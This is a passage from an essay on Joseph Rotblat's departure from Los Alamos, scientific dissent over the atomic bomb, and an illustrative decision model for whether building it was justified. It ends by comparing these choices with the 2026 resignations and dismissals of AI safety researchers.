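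Neither Groves nor Bohr made him leave at once. He stayed for about eight months after the dinner.

### Why he left when he did

Rotblat said he left because the war in Europe would end before the bomb was ready and because Germany had stopped trying to build one. He emphasised these reasons differently in the 1985 article, in an interview for an American television series (GBH's *Interview with Joseph Rotblat, 1986*, 1986), and in his later interviews.

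| Account | What he said had decided him |
|---|---|
| Article, 1985 | The war in Europe would end before the bomb was ready, and late in 1944 it became clear that Germany had given up |
| GBH, 1986 | The bomb would not be ready before the war in Europe ended |
| Sherwin, 1989 | Chadwick told him in October 1944 that Germany was not working on a bomb |
| National Security Archive, 1998 | He learned late in 1944 that Germany had stopped long before |

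The two reasons undermine different parts of the case for building the bomb. If the war with Germany was going to end first, the American bomb would come too late to deter Hitler, even if German physicists were still working on one. If Germany had given up on building a bomb, there was no German bomb to deter. By the autumn of 1944, anyone at Los Alamos who followed the war news and knew how far the bomb was from completion could have worked out that the war would end first, but very few people there had good grounds for believing that Germany had given up.

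Rotblat was one of those few because he was friends with Chadwick, who headed the British mission and passed on some of what British intelligence knew. On an earlier visit, Chadwick had told him about strange German structures on the coasts of Normandy and Belgium. British officials suspected Germany might be preparing to fire radioactive material at London. Chadwick asked Rotblat to work out whether this was feasible, and he calculated that the Germans could not make nearly enough of the material.

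Sherwin was surprised by the October date because the Alsos mission did not find the Strasbourg papers until late November, but Rotblat insisted on it. His memory for dates was not perfect. He told Sherwin that he had arrived at Los Alamos in January 1944, but Groves's appointment book shows that he was in Washington on 25 February, on his way there. Still, October is plausible, because the British had told Groves at the beginning of the year that they thought a German weapon unlikely.

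The 1998 interview combines the two reasons most convincingly. Rotblat recalled that soon after he arrived, he saw how enormous the American effort was and doubted that Germany could match it while losing the war. He stayed because he could not rule out that the Germans had found a shortcut, and Chadwick's news removed that doubt. His reasoning was a sensible way to handle uncertainty. But the interview is also the latest account, and by then he had had more than fifty years to put his reasons in order.

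### The security file and the cover story

Chadwick did not want Rotblat to leave and warned that it would cause trouble with the Americans. Captain Peer de Silva, the head of security at Los Alamos, had to approve his release, and he showed Chadwick a thick file on Rotblat. Agents had followed Rotblat for months and reported that he planned to return to England, fly to Soviet-held Poland and parachute in with the secrets of the bomb.

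Rotblat had in fact been visiting a young woman in Santa Fe. He said he was helping her through a bad time and had Chadwick's permission, but the visits broke a security rule. The agents had also given dates and places for conversations that he could show never happened. De Silva accepted that the file was worthless but still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, which was true. His colleagues gave him a farewell party, and he sailed on Christmas Eve.

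Only one scientist is known to have left the project because Germany had no bomb, and he could not share that information with his colleagues. Many of them had joined for the same reason he had, so the information might have mattered more to them than his departure.

He later recalled that some scientists had stayed out of curiosity. Others had thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and planned to oppose any further use once there was peace. Still others had agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. He thought that all of these scientists belonged to a minority with a social conscience, and that most were content to let others decide how to use their work. In 1998 he added that reports of Japanese cruelty to prisoners had changed many people's minds.

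The scientists motivated by curiosity told themselves they would join the debate about using the bomb after the test, which left them only three weeks before Hiroshima. Rotblat did not think he was immune to such reasoning. He wrote in 1985 that he was not a complete pacifist and could not promise to act differently if the same situation arose again.

### What the archives add

Rotblat's story first became widely known through his 1985 article, in which he said he had left out personal matters that were not unimportant. Some of these have since come out. In Wellerstein's summary, Brown argues that Rotblat left partly because the project pushed him out. He had refused British citizenship because he meant to return to Poland, and Groves had let him in only as an exception, at Chadwick's request. Then French scientists on the Canadian side of the project wanted to go back to liberated Paris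 and see Frédéric Joliot, a known communist. Groves objected, and the British and Americans quarrelled over it. The dispute gave Chadwick a reason to remove non-British members of his team.

The French dispute surfaced in December 1944, Wellerstein notes, which counts against it as the main cause. If Rotblat's October date is right, he had already asked to leave, and the dispute can only have made Chadwick and Groves readier to agree. If he misremembered by a month or two, it may have played a larger part. Brown also quotes Chadwick as seeing "very obvious advantages" in Rotblat's return to Liverpool, where Rotblat was to revive the physics department and collate the nuclear data that British scientists were bringing back from America.

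Underwood argues in *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) that Rotblat's papers are inconsistent with parts of his own account. For example, Rotblat wrote that he had packed all his documents in a box that vanished from the train between Washington and New York, yet his archive in Cambridge contains many of his papers from Los Alamos.

Rotblat continued to work in nuclear physics after he left the project. Underwood (2011), in *Joseph Rotblat's return to Liverpool University*, lists a memorandum on nuclear research that Rotblat wrote in February 1945, with plans for particle accelerators at Liverpool and Cambridge. He ran research at Liverpool until he moved to a London medical college in 1950, and Brown points out that he taught people who he knew would work on the British atomic programme. In his 1985 article, Rotblat describes his move into medicine as following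 directly from his work on the bomb, but he made it several years later, after Hiroshima.

These findings weaken the story that Rotblat walked away from the bomb and everything connected with it, but they cast less doubt on his reason for leaving Los Alamos. Wartime papers are a poor guide to that reason because De Silva had told him to hide it. Brown, who knows the documents well, calls the departure "far more complicated" than the article but "no less noble", which seems fair. Rotblat probably left because he thought his work had lost its purpose, and his superiors were also happy for him to go.

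### Whether he was the only one

The claim that Rotblat was unique comes in several versions. GBH wrongly describes him as the only scientist ever to quit the Manhattan Project. The physicist Edward Condon resigned as associate director of Los Alamos in the spring of 1943, after about six weeks, largely because he could not accept Groves's security rules. Given the project's high turnover, many others must have left for ordinary reasons.

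A narrower claim is that Rotblat was the only scientist who left on grounds of conscience. Historians have found no other clear case, but they would probably have missed Rotblat too if he had not written his article, because he left under a cover story and kept quiet about it for forty years. Another scientist with the same doubts could have gone back to a university in 1944, pleading ill health or family trouble, and left no sign of the real reason. It is therefore safer to call Rotblat the only one known. Even if there were a few others, they were very few compared with the thousands of scientists who stayed.

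### Those who refused to join

Refusing to join differed from leaving because most who refused did so while a German bomb still seemed possible. They knew the argument about Germany and either rejected it or thought it did not justify their taking part.

Lise Meitner fled Berlin in 1938 to escape the Nazis, and a few months later she and her nephew, Otto Frisch, gave the first physical explanation of fission. In 1943 the British invited her to join their mission to the United States. She was poorly paid in Sweden and had no proper laboratory, but she answered that she would have nothing to do with a bomb. *Shadow of the Bomb*, Marnham's review of Brown's biography of Rotblat, also names Max Born, a German refugee in Edinburgh, among the leading physicists who refused to take part.

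Franco Rasetti had been Fermi's close collaborator in Rome before he moved to Quebec. Early in 1943, two physicists from the British and Canadian laboratory in Montreal offered him a place there. Rasetti refused because he did not believe that any good could come of atomic weapons. He later gave up physics almost entirely and became an authority on fossils and alpine flowers.

Oppenheimer asked Isidor Rabi of Columbia University to be his deputy at Los Alamos, but Rabi turned the job down. He objected that a weapon of mass destruction should not be the outcome of three centuries of physics. He also thought that radar, which he was already working on, would do more to win the war. He still visited Los Alamos as an adviser and watched the first test.

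None of these refusals noticeably delayed the bomb. The laboratories found other people, and because the work was secret, hardly anyone knew these scientists had been asked to join. Refusing did spare Meitner and Rasetti from having to ask themselves later whether they should have stopped. Given his position, Rotblat had to keep asking how strong the German threat was and act on the answer.

### Objections from inside Los Alamos

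Robert Wilson led the cyclotron group in which Rotblat had worked. Around the start of 1945 he put up notices for a meeting on what the "gadget", the laboratory's name for the bomb, would mean for civilisation. Oppenheimer advised him against holding it, but Wilson went ahead. He remembered about twenty people coming, while others have recalled more.

Oppenheimer came too, and persuaded them to carry on. By Wilson's account, he argued that the worst outcome would be for the war to end with the bomb still a military secret, because governments would then found the United Nations without knowing about it, and the next war would be fought with atomic weapons. He said they should therefore demonstrate that the bomb worked before the founding conference opened in San Francisco in April.

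This new reason for speed had nothing to do with Germany. It also came with a deadline, which the laboratory missed, since delegates signed the United Nations Charter on 26 June and the first test took place on 16 July. Late June would have been a natural time to meet again if anyone at Los Alamos had taken the argument literally, but the scientists were working harder than ever to prepare the test. Wilson said decades later that he regretted not having considered leaving when Germany surrendered, and that he could not remember anyone around him suggesting it.

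Wilson's meeting did not slow the work or change a decision, and it may have made some people more comfortable about staying. But it shows that scientists at Los Alamos could meet to discuss the bomb's consequences despite the secrecy, if one of them was stubborn enough to arrange it.

### The Franck Report

The strongest objections came from the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago. By 1945 its scientists had finished most of their work on the Hanford reactors and had more time to think about what would follow. Byers (2002) writes in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* that as the fear of a German bomb faded, many of the project's scientists began to fear what would come after the war.

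When Arthur Compton recruited James Franck, a German refugee and Nobel laureate, Franck agreed on condition that he could put his views to the highest officials if the United States was about to have a bomb before any other country. He was one of very few people who bargained in advance for a say in what would happen if the United States won the race. The condition obliged Compton to get him a hearing, but it did not give Franck the power to stop anything.

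In June 1945 Franck chaired a committee of seven that included Szilard, Glenn Seaborg and the biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch. In their report of 11 June, they argued that the United States could not keep its advantage for long, because the basic science was widely known and other countries had uranium. They expected an arms race to begin as soon as the bomb became public. They thought only an international agreement to control atomic energy could give lasting protection, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust such an agreement required. They proposed instead to demonstrate the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island.

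The Franck committee based its case mainly on American security, which it argued would suffer if the bomb were used without warning, rather than on the suffering of Japanese civilians. This argument was the kind most likely to move Stimson. The committee's case was weaker on the war itself. Compton forwarded the report with a note saying that it did not discuss the lives that using the bomb might save. The report also did not resolve the risk that a demonstration would fail, or would work but leave Japan's leaders unmoved.

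Franck took the report to Washington but could not see Stimson and left it with an aide. There is no good evidence that Stimson read it. On 16 June four senior physicists, Compton, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Oppenheimer, told the Interim Committee that they could not suggest any demonstration likely to end the war. The committee stood by its recommendation to use the bomb without warning.

### The Szilard petition

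Szilard then tried to reach the president directly. His first draft of a petition, in early July, opposed the use of atomic bombs on Japan in strong moral terms. He softened it to win more support, and seventy scientists in Chicago, including Szilard, signed the version of 17 July. The signatories asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. They wrote that they had once feared an atomic attack by Germany, but that Germany's defeat had removed this danger.

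The Army asked for the views of more scientists, and on 12 July the laboratory's director, Farrington Daniels, polled 150 of those working there, offering them five choices.

| Preferred course | Share of the 150 |
|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the way that would be most effective in forcing a quick surrender | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 46% |
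| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States before Japanese observers, then another chance to surrender | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it in the war | 11% |
| Keep it secret and do not use it in the war | 2% |

The most popular answer, a "military demonstration in Japan", was ambiguous because it could mean an attack on an isolated base or on a city. Compton later used the poll as evidence that most scientists supported what the government did. Still, 85 per cent chose something other than the most effective immediate use. Hardly any of them wanted to keep the bomb hidden, so the poll does not support the idea that large numbers secretly wished the project had failed.

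The petition did not circulate at Los Alamos. Edward Teller, whom Szilard had asked to collect signatures, later said that Oppenheimer had talked him out of it by arguing that scientists should not use their prestige to influence political decisions, although Oppenheimer had just advised on such a decision himself. Compton sent the Chicago petition up through Army channels on 24 July, and the order to bomb went out the next day. Groves did not pass the petition to Stimson's office until 1 August. Truman was at Potsdam and apparently never saw it.

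The protests had no effect on the bombing, but they gave scientists practice in organising and arguments about international control, both of which proved useful within weeks. Physics Today's *The early days of Pugwash* traces the Federation of American Scientists to groups that formed after the attacks on Japan. These groups helped to defeat a bill that would have given the armed forces a large role in running atomic energy after the war. Rabinowitch, who had helped to write the Franck Report, edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* from December 1945 until his death in 1973. Once secrecy lifted, scientists who had stayed on the project and objected could speak with more authority than outsiders.

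Scientists who objected could also put their jobs at risk. In November 1946 Groves wrote to David Lilienthal, the head of the new civilian Atomic Energy Commission, that he had employed people of doubtful loyalty because he needed their knowledge. He saw no reason the commission could not now get rid of them. Wellerstein thinks Groves probably had Szilard in mind, among others.

### The arguments for leaving and for staying

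Most of the scientists who stayed could have said that leaving would achieve nothing because somebody else would do their work. For one person this is usually nearly true. Rotblat had been measuring the gamma rays that accompany fission, and nobody has suggested that his departure delayed the bomb. If losing a physicist would set a project back a week, and a replacement makes up six days of that, then leaving delays the project by one day.

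The argument that a scientist who left would be replaced is strong against leaving alone but weak against leaving as a group. The world had few experts on implosion, and a laboratory that lost ten of them at once could not have replaced them quickly. In the first half of 1945, the delay could have kept the bomb out of the war. But scientists would have had to discuss leaving before they could do it together, and those at Los Alamos who knew most about Germany were under orders not to talk.

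Another reason to stay is to keep some influence. Franck would have had no claim to Stimson's attention if he had stayed out of the project. But he had little influence even so. His report arrived after the Interim Committee had made its main recommendation, and the scientists the committee consulted supported using the bomb. Influence depends on reaching the people who decide, and reaching them early. It also depends on being hard to replace, so this argument is hard to combine with the first. A physicist who is so replaceable that leaving would make no difference probably cannot change policy by staying. Oppenheimer could have made a large difference by leaving or by staying.

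The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that complaints from inside an organisation are more effective when the people making them might leave. But if the most critical members leave, the organisation loses those who would have complained most effectively. Nobody in Chicago or Los Alamos threatened to resign over the use of the bomb, so officials could ignore the Franck Report and the petition without harming the work.

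Leaving can also signal to colleagues and the public that something is wrong. Rotblat's departure sent no such signal, because his colleagues thought he was worried about his wife. He could not have announced his reason without breaking the law and telling Germany and Japan about the bomb. His example became influential only after 1985, too late to affect the decision that had made him leave.

The argument from complicity does not depend on any of these effects. On this view, people are responsible for what they help to make, even if others would have made it without them. Rotblat wrote that the experience had made him want to decide for himself how his work would be applied. He told Sherwin that he felt a special responsibility because he had started the work in Liverpool. One can answer that leaving does not undo what a person has already contributed, and that those who made a dangerous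 thing possible should stay to help control it. This is a respectable position, but without some evidence that the person is helping to control it, the same reasoning can justify staying in any job indefinitely.

The race rationale is also easy to accept for the wrong reasons. Rotblat thought some colleagues stayed for their careers. Nielsen (2023), in *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'*, describes meeting a senior employee of an AI start-up who put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity at about 50 per cent. When he asked why they worked there, the employee replied that "in the meantime I get to have a nice house and car". Nielsen has heard more thoughtful justifications from others, though too many of them struck him as self-serving. He recommends trying to understand how the Manhattan Project's scientists reasoned before judging them.

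### The AI departures of 2026

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI developer. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor its rival OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to the danger then surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). Digital Market Reports (October 2026) reported that by early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

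On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, made a general appeal in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). Appealing to many people at once partly answers the argument from replaceability, since a company can replace one safety researcher much more easily than most of a team. It also raises Hirschman's problem. If those who care most about safety leave, the people who remain to decide when a system is too dangerous will on average be less worried about the danger.

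The case for staying is stronger for some of these researchers than it was for anyone at Los Alamos. Rotblat's measurements could only help to make a bomb, whereas a safety researcher's work on keeping an AI system under control could reduce the danger even if the company would build the system anyway. Employees can also examine unreleased models and may be the first to notice a problem. According to the same newsletter, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction at more than 10 per cent within a decade but judged current models to be low-risk. Someone who believes both can reasonably think that the important decisions are still to come and want to be there for them.

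Whether a safety researcher should work at an AI company depends largely on whether the research makes AI safer or mainly makes it easier to sell. If better safety methods let the company release more powerful systems sooner, the researcher may be speeding up what they hope to prevent. It also depends on whether the company would listen. A researcher who stays to have influence should be able to say what they expect in return, as Franck did when he joined, and what would make them leave.

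OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers bears on that question, but the facts are disputed. On 9 October the company announced that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust", saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026) that the three rejected this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how they communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, but that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

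If the three are right, OpenAI punished them for objecting, which is what makes staying worthwhile, and others will be more cautious. They wrote that they feared communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement. If OpenAI is right, it enforced an ordinary rule on confidential information, and other employees can learn little from the case about whether they can object. An outsider cannot settle this from the two sides' statements. Either way, the three did not choose to leave, so they are not examples of exit as Coxon and Rotblat are.

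All of these people could make their case in public within days, which Rotblat could not. Colleagues, journalists and politicians learned of Coxon's resignation while the companies were still deciding what to build. Companies can restrict what former employees disclose, but a person can say that a technology is dangerous without revealing how it works. The ability to warn the public, which Rotblat lacked in 1944, is therefore an argument for leaving in 2026, provided that the person who leaves explains why.

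Their reasons also differed from Rotblat's. He left because Germany had dropped out of the race, and he might well have stayed if Chadwick had told him that Germany was close to a bomb. In 2026 the AI companies still had active competitors in the United States and China, so an employee who accepted the race rationale could not use Rotblat's reason for leaving. Coxon's warning about extinction is a different kind of objection, because a system that nobody can control would be dangerous even if the most responsible country built it first. This makes Coxon closer to Rasetti, who thought the weapon itself was the danger and did not wait to hear how far the Germans had got.

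## Whether starting and continuing were justified on what was known

Franco Rasetti refused to work on the bomb because he thought no good could come of it, whoever had it. Joseph Rotblat joined the project, then left once he no longer expected a German bomb. A judgement of the Manhattan Project has to weigh both the danger of the weapon itself and the chance that Germany would get it. A simple decision model puts the two on the same scale.

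### A model with illustrative numbers

Building the weapon is worthwhile if

*p* × *e* × *H* > *C*.

Here *p* is the chance that the rival succeeds in time to use the weapon, and *H* is the harm if only the rival has it. *e* is the share of that harm that having one's own bomb would prevent (*q* in the earlier inequality). *C* is the combined expense and harm of building the bomb, including the lasting danger of the weapon's existence.

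Nobody can measure these quantities, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Let *H* be 100, *e* 0.5 and *C* 3. An American bomb then prevents 50 points of harm if Germany succeeds and none if it does not. The threshold is 3 ÷ 50, or 0.06, so building is justified if Germany has more than a 6 per cent chance of success. At *p* = 0.10, building prevents 5 points of expected harm, which exceeds *C* by 2. At *p* = 0.01, it prevents only 0.5 points, which is less than *C*, so the government should not build.

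The project therefore made sense even if a German bomb was unlikely. A government that builds because it sees a 10 percent chance of a German bomb makes the right decision, even though nine times out of ten it will find that it didn't need to build.

If *C* consists of 1 for spending and 2 for lasting danger, then halfway through the spending only 2.5 of it remains, because money already spent can't be recovered. The chance of German success needed to justify the project then falls from 0.06 to 0.05. Even after all the money is spent, it falls only to 0.04, because the government can still avoid most of the danger by not finishing the bomb. Past spending is therefore a reason to continue at a slightly lower chance of German success than would have justified starting, but not at a chance below 0.04.

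### What it was worth to know about Germany

Suppose officials could learn for certain, before committing themselves, whether Germany would succeed. At *p* = 0.10, there is a one-in-ten chance that it would, in which case they build and gain 50 − 3 = 47. Otherwise they build nothing and lose nothing. On average they gain 4.7, compared with 2 if they build without knowing. The information is therefore worth 2.7, which is more than the entire budget for the bomb. Two-thirds of that value comes from avoiding the lasting danger, and the rest from saving money.

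Even a fairly unreliable intelligence source can be valuable. Such a source might send a reassuring report 90 per cent of the time when Germany is not going to succeed, and 30 per cent of the time when it is. If the initial chance of German success is *p* = 0.10, a reassuring report lowers it to about 3.6 per cent, below the threshold, and an alarming one raises it to about 44 per cent. Officials who build only after an alarming report gain about 3 on average, so this source is worth about 1, as much as the construction budget.

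Information has this value only if it reaches the people who decide and they would act on it. Watson (2018), in *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed*, argues that Britain had such information and kept it to itself. In his account, several independent sources told the British in mid-1942 that Germany would not build a bomb, but the Americans did not hear of it until the very end of 1943, when it was too late to turn back. He gives several possible reasons for the silence: intelligence services protect their sources, the two countries had fallen out over nuclear research, and some British officials worried that good news would weaken the Allied effort.

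Watson probably overstates how much the British knew. His best source is Paul Rosbaud, the science editor in Berlin, whose file remains closed. The physicist Harry Lustig, in a letter published by the American Physical Society, finds good evidence that Rosbaud reported Germany's decision in 1942. But in *Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects*, a conference abstract, he calls the published account of Rosbaud's spying "thinly documented". Lustig also accepts that the news might not have stopped the project. If officials in London and Washington wanted a bomb whatever Germany did, even accurate news would not have changed their decision.

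Preston (2017) takes the opposite view, that the Allies did not know there was no threat until shortly before Germany surrendered, and that uncertainty and fear of the worst drove them to build the bomb. Preston is right about what the Allies knew if knowing means being certain, but officials could have reconsidered with only enough evidence to bring *p* below the threshold. The evidence the British had by 1943 could have done that if the Americans had seen and trusted it.

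Watson is also too pessimistic about the timing. Roosevelt approved full production in June 1942, within days of the meeting where Rosbaud is supposed to have heard the news, so a report could hardly have reached him first. But the government spent more than four-fifths of the money after the end of 1943, so news that arrived in the autumn of 1942, or even a year later, could still have saved most of it.

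American scientists had some easy ways to learn more about German work on a bomb. In the autumn of 1942, Houghton reports, they suggested sending colleagues to neutral Switzerland to collect German and French journals and talk to European physicists. Then the émigré physicists Hans Bethe and Victor Weisskopf heard that Heisenberg would lecture in Zurich that December. They first thought of sending someone to talk to him, but realised that any questions about a bomb would reveal the Allies' own interest. They proposed kidnapping him instead, with Weisskopf himself going to Zurich. The military authorities refused, and Weisskopf later called the idea "harebrained". The need to keep the American project secret thus made it harder to learn about the German one.

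### Judging 1941, 1943 and late 1944

The table applies the model to three stages of the project. It uses the rough estimates given earlier for the chance of a German bomb, and higher ones obtained by doubling both the chance of a serious attempt and the chance that it would succeed. The mid-1942 estimate also stands in for 1941, because feasibility was less certain in 1941 but Germany had more time.

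| Stage | Share of money spent | Remaining *C* | Threshold | Estimated *p* | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting, 1941 to 1942 | Almost none | 3 | 6% | 10% | 40% |
| End of 1943 | 18% | 2.82 | 5.6% | 3% | 12% |
| December 1944 | 65% | 2.35 | 4.7% | 0.25% | 1% |

The decision of October 1941 is the easiest to defend, because Roosevelt approved only research and left the decision on production for later. The contracts that Bush listed the following March came to about a thousandth of the bomb's eventual cost, and nobody had yet created any lasting danger. Even a 1 per cent chance of a German bomb would have justified that much. The production plan of June 1942 was a much larger commitment, but a 10 per cent chance would have justified it too. A sceptic who put the chance at 5 per cent would have had a case for waiting, though Bush had almost no information to support that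 or any other figure.

By the end of 1943 a reasonable person could have decided either way, because the government should have stopped or at least paused on the lower estimate and continued on the higher one. Those who had seen the British evidence had good reason to prefer the lower estimate, but those in Washington who had not seen it could honestly have believed the higher one. Better information would have been most useful then, because it could have changed the right decision and most of the money was still unspent.

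In December 1944 both estimates fall far below the threshold. If a German monopoly would have been five times as bad as assumed, making *H* 500, the threshold drops to just under 1 per cent. The central estimate is still below it, and the higher one is barely above it. By December 1944 *e* had also fallen, because Groves expected the war in Europe to end before the first American bombs were ready.

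Anyone who defends continuing after Strasbourg therefore has to add another benefit to the left side, such as a shorter war with Japan. With Germany almost out of the calculation, that benefit would have had to exceed about 2.35. Only 0.35 of this is money, so the cost of finishing the plants was never a serious objection. The decision depended on whether a quicker victory was worth the lasting danger of the weapon.

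### The inputs in dispute

Historians disagree most openly about *p*. Popp and colleagues disagree with Walker about how hard the German scientists tried, and so about how easily their government could have started a serious programme. Watson and Preston disagree about how much anyone outside Germany could have known, which bears more directly on the Allies' decision.

*H* and *e* both depend on Hitler. Houghton quotes a passage from Speer's memoirs in which Hitler watches a newsreel about the bombing of Warsaw in 1939. When it ended with a montage of the British Isles blowing up, Hitler cried out, "That is how we will annihilate them!" Speer was sure that Hitler would have used atomic bombs on England without hesitating. Speer wrote this long afterwards, with his own reputation to protect, but most people who knew the regime would have agreed with him.

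If Speer was right that Hitler would not have hesitated to use the bomb, a German monopoly would have been terrible, which raises *H*. But Hitler might not have feared retaliation either, which lowers *e*. Rotblat came to think so after Hiroshima. The two effects partly cancel, so evidence of Hitler's recklessness supports building a deterrent less strongly than it first appears to.

The size of *H* also depends on how many bombs Germany could have made. Even the project imagined by Popp and colleagues would have produced only a few. They could have destroyed London and perhaps forced a truce, but would not have given Germany lasting control of the world.

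The lasting danger in *C* is the hardest input to estimate. If it is 10 instead of 2, the threshold rises to 22 per cent, and even starting is no longer justified at *p* = 0.10. The government should count only the danger that its own decision adds, which is small if other countries would soon have built the bomb anyway. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher on existential risk, gives reason to think it was larger. In *Are you really in a race?* he suggests that the American effort brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. He speculates that a bomb first built after Stalin's death in March 1953 might have been easier to bring under international control. The decade is a guess, and a later bomb might have appeared in a more dangerous crisis.

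People at the time could have taken this danger into account. When Fermi's reactor first ran in December 1942, Szilard, one of the people who had worked hardest to bring it about, shook Fermi's hand and said he thought the day would go down as "a black day in the history of mankind". Judging the decision *ex ante*, on what people knew when they made it, means including the dangers they could foresee as well as those they chose to discuss.

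### Belfield, Ruhl and the problem of hindsight

Belfield writes that the scientists were "arguably right, ex ante" to work on a project to deter Hitler. But he calls the sprint a mistake in hindsight, because Germany had no comparable programme and the main effect was to hasten the arrival of nuclear weapons.

Christian Ruhl, who was finishing a report on military uses of AI, commented beneath the essay that he saw some hindsight bias in it. Belfield had not asked what would have happened if the scientists' worst fears had been correct. A murderous regime might have got the bomb first and dominated its region permanently, or even become a global superpower. Ruhl did not think scepticism was obviously the right response to great uncertainty about an enemy. He would weigh the possible outcomes instead, and he thought the American decision was right given what people knew.

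Belfield agreed that the actions of 1939 to 1942 were defensible, but replied that accurate information would have been useful in 1942 and 1943. He also found it striking that the programme did not stop when that information arrived in 1944. Another reader asked whether the tragedy was Einstein's letter, as in the essay's subtitle, or the decision to continue. It was the decision to continue, judging by the figures above.

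Belfield and Ruhl's views soon moved closer together. In a joint article later that year, *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), they wrote that the scientists were "surely right" to lead the sprint in 1942 given the limited intelligence they had. They also argued that a mistaken sprint is not always what the political scientist Charles Glaser calls suboptimal arming, a build-up that does not suit a state's security environment.

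Their original disagreement still affects which rule a government should follow next time. In his essay, Belfield recommends that people be "highly confident" that a rival is sprinting before they support a sprint of their own. If that means 90 per cent confidence, the rule fits the model only when *C* is about 45, nearly as much as the 50 points of harm that building would prevent. This seems too strict for the bomb in 1942, because Roosevelt would have had to do nothing about a 50 per cent chance that Hitler would get the weapon first.

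Ruhl's approach suits the decision of 1942 better, but it can be abused. An official who treats the worst case as infinitely bad can justify building at any *p* above zero, and no evidence about the rival can end the project. To weigh the worst case properly, an official has to estimate how bad and how likely it is, and lower the probability when reassuring news arrives. Groves did neither when he insisted on explaining away every worrying report before he would dismiss the German threat.

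Another reader asked Belfield how anyone could have argued for delay in the middle of a total war. He replied that not sprinting was the normal choice. Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union recognised that a bomb would be hugely expensive and would probably come too late to affect the war, and none made an effort on the American scale. This comparison is less persuasive than it looks, because the United States was much richer and out of reach of enemy bombers, and Britain wanted the bomb enough to join the American project.

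But Belfield's comparison suggests how the Americans could have estimated *p* better. In November 1941 the National Academy's committee expected a bomb to take three or four years. Speer and his physicists made the same forecast in June 1942 and decided that was too long to wait. American officials could have asked how a German government that needed weapons quickly would respond to a similar forecast. They mostly asked how soon Germany would finish a bomb, and assumed it had decided to build one.

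### Einstein's regret

Einstein never worked on the bomb, and the Army had refused him a security clearance in 1940, but people held him responsible for it. *Newsweek* interviewed him in 1947 for an article headlined "The Man Who Started It All". *Einstein Feared a Nazi Atom Bomb* (Lipscombe, 2019) quotes him as saying that if he had known the Germans would not succeed, "I would never have lifted a finger." The American Museum of Natural History gives the ending as "I would have done nothing", so the exact wording is uncertain.

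In expressing this regret, Einstein was describing what he would have done with information he did not have. In the model, anyone who knows that *p* is zero declines to build, so his regret does not prove that the letter to Roosevelt was a mistake, though it is often cited as proof. He explained his choice in a Japanese magazine in 1952, writing that he had been well aware of the danger to mankind but "did not see any other way out", as National Geographic (2017) reports.

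Einstein was harsher with himself in 1954, when he told his old friend, the chemist Linus Pauling, that signing the letter was the "one great mistake" of his life. The Jerusalem Post's *How Dr. Einstein learned to stop worrying and love the bomb* quotes the remark but leaves out what followed it in Pauling's diary, where Einstein added that there had been some justification because of the danger that the Germans would make bombs. He also said the letter had recommended making atomic bombs, which it had not. He seems to have blamed himself for the whole project, though other people decided on most of it after 1941. His regret is good evidence of how much weight he came to give the lasting danger from the bomb, but not that he judged badly in 1939.

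### Between building and waiting

The government had several options short of a full production programme, even if Einstein saw no alternative. They differ in how much protection they would have given against a German bomb and in how easily the government could have reversed them.

The government could have continued **research without production**, paying for physics, plant design and small pilot plants but building factories only when it saw signs that Germany was doing so. If this research costs 0.1 and *p* is 0.10, the policy does better than building at once when officials have at least a 45 per cent chance of noticing a German programme in time. That would have been difficult, because the Manhattan Project took about three years from its formal start to produce material for four bombs, so the Allies would have had to notice German plants early in their construction to avoid falling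 years behind. The Americans could not have relied on their own intelligence for this in 1942, though with full access to British sources they might have. Germany itself did research without production, and its government found it easy to go no further.

**Sabotage** would have directly reduced *p*, Germany's chance of success. At *p* = 0.10, the expected harm without an American bomb is 10. Building a bomb with *e* = 0.5 reduces it to 5. Sabotage that halves *p* does the same without the lasting danger, and would also have brought *p* below the threshold for building. Fredrik Lundberg, commenting on the article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that sabotage and winning the war first were both better answers to Hitler than an American bomb. The Allies attacked the heavy-water plant in Norway, but HistoryNet notes that the Germans quickly rebuilt it. A uranium bomb made by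 separating isotopes also needed no heavy water, so attacking that plant could not prevent one, and the Allies could only sabotage plants they could locate. In 1942 sabotage was a good addition to the American project but too uncertain to replace it.

Defence could have helped against one lesser threat. In July 1942 Compton warned that Germany might drop radioactive material on Allied cities within months, and he asked a Chicago colleague to organise detection equipment. An American fission bomb was years away, too late to counter such an attack. Instruments and evacuation plans might have saved lives, though they would have done little against a fission bomb.

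**Better intelligence** would have improved every other option without committing the government to anything. Its main drawback was the risk of revealing the American project, but the government could have reduced that risk by pooling what the Allies already knew before sending anyone abroad. Washington did not put Groves in charge of this intelligence work until fifteen months after Roosevelt had approved production.

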